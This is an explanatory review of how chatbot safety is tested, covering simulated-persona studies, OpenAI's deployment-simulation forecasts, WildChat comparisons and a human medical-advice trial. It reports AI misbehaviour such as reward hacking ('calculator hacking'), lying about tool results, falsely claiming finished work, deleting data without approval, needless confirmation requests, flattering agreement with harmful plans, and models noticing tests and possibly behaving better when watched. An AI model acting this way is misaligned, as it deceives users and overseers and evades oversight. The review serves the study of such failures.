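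Claude models played the users and did the main scoring, and a Claude model came out safest. Scoring bias towards Claude is probably not the main reason, because GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations and its overall risk scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the original ones (the maximum is 1). But rescoring can't rule out an effect of the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was talking to a copy of itself, and other chatbots might have done better or worse with a different simulated user.

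Two of the study's broader claims go beyond its data. The name "vulnerability-amplifying" implies that the user gets worse, but the users were simulated and the researchers measured only the chatbot's replies. The researchers also suggest that reducing one kind of harm could increase another, because some kinds of harm tended to occur in different conversations. But they did not change a chatbot to test this, and a single scale running from helpful to harmful accounted for 62% of the variation in the 13 scores.

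### Companion apps and child users

Juneja and Lomidze's test of companion apps produced a failure rate. They had nine personas talk to Replika, starting with about 40 friendly exchanges because such apps may treat new users differently from familiar ones. The personas then went through 25 risky scenarios, some shared and some specific to one group. A second model checked each message before it was sent and returned it for rewriting if it didn't fit the persona or scenario, which happened for about a quarter of the messages.

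GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. When the same personas and scenarios were run on Character.ai, a rival app, it judged 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. GPT-5's safety labels matched the researchers' own in 87% of the 250 Replika exchanges they checked by hand, so a difference of a few percentage points would mean little, but the gap between the apps is much larger, at 20.5 points.

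Replika's total appears to include the friendly opening exchanges, which lowers its rate of harmful replies. For the scenarios alone, the published results give a rate of about 18%. The rate varied widely between scenarios. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenarios about anxiety or active suicidal thoughts, but 47% of its replies were harmful when a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people, as were 62.5% in two of the eating-disorder scenarios. Replika typically failed by agreeing warmly with the user, for instance by promising to support a plan not to eat. Like the chatbots Common Sense Media tested, it did not perform worst on the most explicit danger.

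Rath and colleagues created 560 child personas with various personalities and interests, and had each one talk with six language models for up to five turns. Even the Llama models, which did best, gave at least one harmful reply in about 30% of conversations, a measure the paper calls the "defect rate". Only a quarter of the harmful conversations had a harmful first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed most of them.

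The team also created 560 adult personas. On sexual content, the defect rate was 75% for children and 17% for adults. Rath and colleagues conclude that children are at much greater risk, but they generated new personas and tasks for the adults. The gap may therefore reflect what the simulated children asked as well as how the models treated them. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4o.

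In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) used simulated children who were curious or upset but had no instructions to defeat the safeguards. They scored four newer models, including GPT-5, for safety on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.72 with simulated children aged 6 to 8 and 0.80 with those aged 9 to 11. These are quality scores, so 0.72 does not mean that 28% of replies were harmful. Murali and colleagues claim only that their simulated children's language is plausible, because there is no large collection of real conversations between children and AI to check it against. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) adds that models can become less child-safe when a simulated child keeps asking follow-up questions.

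### ImpactBench

The largest of these tests, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than crises. It turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's behaviour. Of these, 460 concern desirable behaviour, such as encouraging the user to reason independently, and 349 concern undesirable behaviour, such as making the user's decision for them. For each question, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models this way produced 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

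The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and the undesirable behaviour in 46.9% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Much of this undesirable behaviour is far milder than what CCDH counted. The worst results were in learning, where the undesirable behaviour includes doing a student's work without teaching them anything.

The teenage and adult versions have the same goals, so comparing them is fairer than comparing two separately generated sets of users. Models supported independent reasoning less often with teenagers than with adults, and more often encouraged teenagers to depend on the chatbot. The simulated users' messages also vary with their age and the chatbot's replies, so the difference is not due only to the chatbot being told the user's age.

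As in SIM-VAIL, the simulated user has a hidden aim of making the chatbot fail. It must also make certain moves at set turns, such as mentioning a deadline when the chatbot won't decide for it. Ten experts on the team reviewed 86 conversations and judged the user at least somewhat realistic in 81% of them, but also significantly or extremely pressuring in 71%.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues measured how much the adversarial instructions mattered by removing them in a smaller experiment with 48 scenarios. The failure rate was 39.8% with the instructions and 35.9% without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the instructions may have made no difference or a substantial one. This is weak evidence that the failures would persist with a less determined user. A larger sample and a user without preset moves would make it stronger.

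Another weakness ImpactBench shares with SIM-VAIL is that some models had two roles. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were among the ten chatbots tested, but Sonnet also played the users and Luna also acted as judge. Outside experts checked some of the judgements, and their majority verdict agreed with Luna's in 83% of cases. That is respectable for questions such as whether praise amounts to flattery, but it leaves room for error when two models have similar scores.

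### What the percentages count

The published figures look comparable until their units are written next to them:

| Test | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH, accounts | 75% | Prompts that drew a harmful reply |
| CCDH, API | 53% | Replies to 60 prompts, each sent 20 times |
| Clark | 32% | Bad ideas endorsed under pressure |
| Brewster and colleagues | 53% | Conversations rated less than fully appropriate |
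| Juneja and Lomidze, Replika | 15% | Replies judged harmful |
| Rath and colleagues, Llama models | About 30% | Conversations with at least one harmful reply |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 47% | Conversations showing the undesirable behaviour under test |

Replika's 15% and the Llama models' 30% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of replies and the second a share of conversations. If 15.2% of replies were harmful and the failures were scattered at random, 56% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one. Replika's failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, so the true share would be lower, but there is no reason to think Replika is safer. CCDH and Brewster's team both reported 53%, but CCDH counted dangerous answers to single prompts, while Brewster's team included conversations in which the chatbot was merely less helpful than it should have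 been.

None of these percentages is a share of real users' conversations. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed research on how chatbots respond to suicidal users and found that none of the tests designed to imitate teenagers had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. It is therefore unclear how closely the messages from Bridget or any other simulated teenager resemble what a teenager in trouble would type.

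## How well do samples of real conversations predict failures after release?

OpenAI replayed old conversations to forecast how often its new models would fail, a method it calls deployment simulation. When it compared the forecasts with what the models did after release, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. The method was good at predicting which failures would become much more or much less common. Across all the failures it covered, though, it did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one.

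### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen turn, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
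3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of failure, and have another model apply it to every new reply. The share of replies it marks as failures is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 ten messages, and the sample includes the sixth. The researchers keep the first five exchanges unchanged, and GPT-5.4 answers only the sixth message. If the grader marks 30 of 200,000 such replies as harassment, the forecast is 15 per 100,000 replies. The forecast is per reply, so users who send more messages count for more.

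The new model therefore continues a conversation that the old one has shaped. If GPT-5.2 spent five replies calming a user down, the test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have made things worse from the start. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Extra turns may add little for most failures, but they could matter more for harms that build up over a conversation, like those SIM-VAIL was designed to provoke.

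The data consisted of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from August 2025 to March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 types of failure. Eleven were categories of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were failures of honesty or diligence, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

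### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

In its blog post on the method, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. According to the paper, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these later forecasts. The team produced its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

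Over the three releases, 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a log scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 the same as a rise from 100 to 200. This is less impressive than it sounds because some failures were more than 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks common failures above rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's actual rates. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5, the same figure OpenAI's blog post gives for the simulation across releases.

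Individual failures show more of what the simulation adds. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
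| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing a tool's results, became three times as common. The simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly, while assuming no change would have given a figure far too low. The rate of fabricated facts rose only slightly, but the simulation forecast that it would fall by half, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

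The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. The score was based on how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 types of failure but slightly worse on average. The one-sided test gave p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three. Common failures weigh heavily in this score. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

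Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the failures whose rates changed most, which matter more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A company would certainly rather have advance notice of a tripling than a slightly better estimate of a stable rate. But it doesn't know before the release which rates will change most. When a simulation forecasts a large change, the company still has to decide whether to believe it, and this simulation wrongly forecast a large drop in fabricated facts.

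### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1, produced both the method's best result and its worst. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found calculator hacking, so it would have alerted OpenAI in advance. The old conversations contained no examples of the habit, but the new model produced some when it answered the old messages. Nobody had to think of the habit and write a test for it. A persona test might also have revealed it, but only if someone had invented a user who needed arithmetic done and then looked closely at how the model did it.

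For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new type of failure. The team concluded that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the audit detects any type with at least ten examples in the sample of 700,000. Calculator hacking is the only real case that supports this assumption, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it was fairly common.

The simulation found the habit but badly underestimated how often it would occur. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The paper's figure shows a larger error than OpenAI's blog post, which says that the method's largest errors "can be roughly 10x". Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

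### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from those of the real product, or because users' conversations change between the old model and the new one. Williams and colleagues call the first *environment error* and the second *prefix error*. To separate them, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. If *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is GPT-5.4's failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and *r*(5.4 → 5.4) its rate on its own, then

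forecast / actual rate = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate]

The first bracket measures prefix error because only the conversations change, and the second measures environment error because only the conditions change.

The two sources of error can cancel out. Suppose the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4 fails at a rate of 20 when it regenerates its own conversations but 10 on the older ones. The forecast is then exactly right, because one error doubles the rate and the other halves it. An accurate forecast is therefore weaker evidence of a realistic simulation than it seems.

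Environment error caused most of the worst misses. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounted for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The team suspects that the main cause was generating replies through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and says it has since fixed this.

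This is better news than the reverse, since OpenAI can improve its own software but can't control what users will ask next month. Prefix error may also grow. The four models were closely related, so the results do not show how well the method would work for a model that people used in new ways. Even while one model was in service, failure rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' hidden instructions may explain some of this. The team used prefixes from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have worked better.

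Tool use is harder to simulate. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, and each result affects what it does next. Researchers can't run an untested model on live systems, because it might cause the damage they want to forecast. For a test on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

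To measure realism, the team showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two apart. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's and the judge's instructions, so the 49.5% figure may be somewhat optimistic for a new model. In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

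### The contest with Challenging Prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI uses in its launch decisions, made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. The researchers first checked which method better predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

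Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 large changes correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. The simulation's successes on extremism also rest on very few cases. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies, which is two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. Still, the random sample did contain a few failures, and a test on which every model gets full marks can't predict any change.

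The team then compared estimates of the actual rates. Challenging Prompts doesn't estimate rates, so the researchers converted its scores using a line fitted, for each category, to just three earlier models. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered before release, 0.006 with the April forecasts, and 0.047 after the team corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, the researchers say the last result isn't confirmatory.

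These results compare a random sample of real conversations with Challenging Prompts, a sample deliberately skewed toward difficult messages from real users. Challenging Prompts contain no invented people, so the results don't show that a usage sample predicts failures better than persona tests do.

OpenAI does run tests with adversarial simulated users, which are much closer to persona tests, but Williams and colleagues did not include them. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) permit a rough comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

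| Failure | Share of replies in tests with simulated users | Per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Fell from 4.7% to 1.5% | Rose from 12.6 to 32.1 |
| Mental health | Fell from 2.5% to 1.5% | Rose from 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Self-harm | Fell from 4.5% to 2.3% | Fell from 5.1 to 3.7 |

Tests with simulated users gave the wrong direction for emotional reliance and mental health (here, reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs). With only three categories and one release, this could easily be chance, and OpenAI may have tested later versions of the models than the ones it first released. Deployment simulation had trouble with both categories too, underestimating GPT-5.2's actual rates.

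### The method in use

OpenAI has used versions of the method in several launches, but its results have been harder to check than the five steps suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies, before other safeguards intervened.

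In July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the apparent fall in harassment probably came from changes in how the company measured it. When OpenAI simulated both models with its updated software, it found significant changes only in disallowed sexual content, which rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and in mental health failures, which fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also said that the software changes made it impossible to validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It therefore skipped the fifth step, which distinguishes a forecast from an ordinary test score.

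OpenAI was able to check environment error by having GPT-5.5 regenerate replies in its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures exclude changes in what users ask, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.5 in the June blog post. OpenAI now bases its forecasts on the difference between two simulations, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out.

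The evidence from internal coding work is more encouraging. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees began using the new model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

### Do models notice that they are being tested?

A forecast is of little use if the model behaves better in the test than after release. OpenAI researchers report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem, since the prompts come from people who were not testing the model.

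Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways. They used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation as a test or not. They also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test, when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
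|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were much closer to real use than to the alignment tests. The rates were slightly lower in simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum post announcing the paper suggests that the rates were lower because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and the basic simulation reproduces fewer of them.

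The first column is easy to overinterpret. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but its reasoning rarely mentioned grading while it solved them. Recognizing a mathematics problem as a test does not make the answer any less genuine. Recognition matters most where a model could misbehave but refrains because someone may be watching. Even in the scheming tests, the share of conversations in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested varied widely. It was 44% in a test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming conversations, and ranged from zero to 14% in the others.

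None of the tests in this comparison contained persona conversations, so the near-100% figures don't show that a model would recognize a conversation with a simulated depressed teenager as a test. The judge relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", which a persona conversation doesn't have to contain. Simulated users may have giveaways of their own, but measuring them would take a separate experiment. The comparison also omitted Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's blog post says that many of its traditional tests use real prompts and don't have the problem of looking like tests.

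Results for newer agents are less reassuring than those for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect Astra's general tendency to think about tests. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge that compares real and simulated continuations, which picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time.

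In the simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If Astra had behaved well only when it noticed the test, excluding tasks where either model showed signs of noticing should have narrowed the gap. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on the remaining tasks. This supports the conclusion that Astra behaves better, as long as the model's reasoning reveals its suspicions. OpenAI found in the same system card that Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of earlier models.

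### The conversations that are missing

The ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues used is a random sample of a restricted group of conversations. Besides users who withhold their data, it excludes:

- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users do not want to keep;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
- traffic through the API, from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models;
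- OpenAI's own employees, and Codex;
- conversations with file attachments, which the team's software could not process.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also left out conversations that included images or other media.

Some of these exclusions could matter a great deal for the harms that persona tests are meant to detect. People may be more likely to use a Temporary Chat, or to withhold their data, when they want to discuss something they would hide from their family. A companion app that uses the API may instruct the model to be affectionate, which ChatGPT's own instructions would not do. A user who uploads a photograph of an injury is missing from the sample whatever their privacy settings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common such cases are or whether the models handle them worse.

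Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. If the sample covers a share *w* of all replies, the overall failure rate is

*w* × (rate in the covered part) + (1 − *w*) × (rate in the excluded part)

Suppose the sample is drawn from only 80% of replies, and 5 per 100,000 of those are failures. If the excluded 20% fail at the same rate, the overall rate is also 5 per 100,000. If they fail ten times as often, the overall rate is 14 per 100,000. A larger sample from the same 80% would estimate their failure rate more precisely but would not reduce the error caused by excluding the other 20%.

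Checking the forecast after release does not reveal failures in the excluded conversations, because OpenAI applies the same exclusions to the conversations it uses for the check. The forecast and the observed rate can match even if both omit these failures. The check can also miss the grader's mistakes, because the same grader judges the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all cases of emotional reliance both before and after release, the two rates can still agree. Williams and colleagues validated their graders beforehand, but the graders for misaligned behaviour depend on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

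### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Academics, governments and safety organisations can't repeat any of this with OpenAI's data, because companies usually cannot share their users' private conversations, even with researchers checking their safety claims. Rival companies can't see one another's conversations either, so they can't compare their models on the same real traffic.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute for real ChatGPT traffic. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its volunteers were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in the new replies with those in the real traffic.

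The paper by Williams and colleagues reports results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. If a failure occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 times means an estimate of about 4 or about 24. WildChat forecasts of which of two models would fail less often were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

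These are respectable results for conversations that were two to three years old. Tests on WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But some of the errors behind the average were very large. Sheahan and Carroll's own analysis, which added GPT-5 and the older model o3, found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast and actual rates. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 11 in either direction, so an outsider who estimated 10 failures per 100,000 replies could not rule out a true rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000.

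WildChat was least accurate for six failures that the researchers associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. These included lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. The two figures must therefore use different measures. Larger errors on agentic failures are still plausible, since WildChat contains few agentic conversations. The comparison also used ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it does not show how well WildChat would predict the failures of a coding agent such as Codex.

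Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which makes some failures harder to recognise. For instance, an answer may present as fact a claim that the reasoning described as uncertain. Without access to the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 times in Sheahan and Carroll's post, which covers more models. The difference in the paper was not statistically significant, so the average effect may be small, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

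About 67% of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such a sample is poorly suited to finding emotional reliance or warning signs spread over a long exchange, but it is more useful for comparing models on everyday failures. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four companies in this way, and their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented situations.

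Williams and colleagues would like other companies to test public conversations against their own private traffic, as OpenAI did. Until they do, it will remain unclear whether WildChat, which contains only conversations with early ChatGPT models, predicts failures equally well for other companies' chatbots. An outside group can carry out the first four steps of a deployment simulation on any model it can access, but it needs the company's help for the fifth.

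## What does testing with a representative sample of people show?

When OpenAI replays an old conversation with a new model, the test ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether the user would have understood, believed or acted on that reply. To find out, researchers recruit people, have them use a chatbot and question them afterwards. In one large test of medical advice, the chatbots named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but only about a third of the people using them named one.

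### Building the sample

Researchers first choose a population, such as adults in the United Kingdom. Ideally they would draw names at random from a complete list, but they often use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up for paid studies. They then set quotas so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and sex.

They can also divide the population into strata, such as age groups, and recruit from each one separately. This provides enough people for a comparison even in small groups, but those groups then take up too much of the sample. Researchers correct for this by weighting:

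population rate = Σ *Wₕ* × *rₕ*

where *Wₕ* is the share of the population in stratum *h* and *rₕ* is the failure rate measured there. Suppose a chatbot misleads 10% of adults under 55 and 30% of those aged 55 or over. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, the unweighted rate is 20%. If the older group makes up 40% of the country's adults, the weighted rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

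Weighting corrects only for the traits that researchers use in the weights. If the pensioners on a panel are more comfortable with computers than other pensioners, counting them more heavily does not remove the difference.

In random assignment, researchers decide by chance who uses the chatbot and who joins a control group without it. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their results is probably due to the chatbot. Conversation logs have no control group. If logs showed ChatGPT users making poor medical decisions, those users might have made the same decisions after searching the web.

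### Ten illnesses and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel company. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, using strata so that each group roughly matched the make-up of the UK population. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

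Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each case described the symptoms, the patient's life and their medical history, including irrelevant details. Participants were therefore playing personas, such as a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The study was designed to have a representative sample of people but not of illnesses.

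For each case, participants chose one of five courses of action, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions, and a participant who named any condition on the list was marked correct on that question. Most participants did two cases, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

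When the researchers gave the chatbots the full text of a case and asked the same questions, the chatbots on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. In each of the three groups of people using chatbots, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action.

The control group was significantly more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, that would mean about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

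The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which matters more to a patient than naming the illness. Across all four groups, 43% of responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 6 percentage points, so the chatbots may have helped or harmed slightly. On their project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgement. Their results support this for naming an illness but not for deciding what to do.

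### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions to see whether the chatbots had failed to suggest them or the participants had failed to use them. Both had happened:

| Share of cases in which the chatbot | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| named a relevant condition when given the full text | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

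On average, success fell from 95% to 69% when a person had to describe the case, and to about half of that by the time the person gave an answer. Someone who read only the chatbots' messages would have found a relevant suggestion in about two-thirds of conversations and missed the later drop. Command R+ scored lowest of the models working alone but highest in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

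Part of the first drop happened because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of chatbot and case, and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In 7 of those, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One participant given the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

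A small omission could change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this case were signs of bleeding around the brain. When one also said that the headache had come on suddenly, GPT-4o correctly advised getting emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots also made mistakes of their own, such as recommending Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

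Some of the drop may also reflect what participants asked. When the researchers tested a chatbot alone, they asked it to name conditions. A participant who asked only whether to see a doctor could have received good advice that named no illness, which would be counted in the table as a missing condition.

The second drop came from participants choosing badly among the chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of these were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

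### The same test with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a language model, GPT-4o, playing every patient in place of the participants. They instructed it to use everyday language, invent no symptoms and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It discussed each case with each chatbot ten times, producing 300 conversations, and then answered the same two questions.

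The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. A developer who had tested the chatbots only on simulated patients would have expected nearly twice as many real participants to name a relevant condition as actually did.

The simulated patients' answers also varied much less than those of real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in all ten conversations or in none, so the ten runs were more like asking one person ten times than asking ten different people. Real participants facing the same case disagreed because they noticed different symptoms, described them differently and interpreted the replies differently.

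A simulation could overestimate everyone's success and still be useful if it identified the cases that real people find hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each chatbot, predicting the human score on a case from the simulated one. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores had almost no relation to the human ones.

For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, which are weak but somewhat informative. Because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means GPT-4o's real users were roughly 33 percentage points more accurate on cases the simulated patients always got right than on cases they always got wrong. With only ten cases per chatbot, the estimates are very uncertain, and zero is well within the margin of error for Command R+. The study also tried only one simulated patient with one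 set of instructions, so other simulated users might match real users better.

Exam questions were no better at predicting the results. The team selected 236 questions on matching topics from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several instances, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the corresponding case.

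### Models from 2024

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have since released much stronger models. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people using them would do better too. The experiment is still a standard reference. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026) relied on it for evidence about the general public and called the three models it had tested "frontier".

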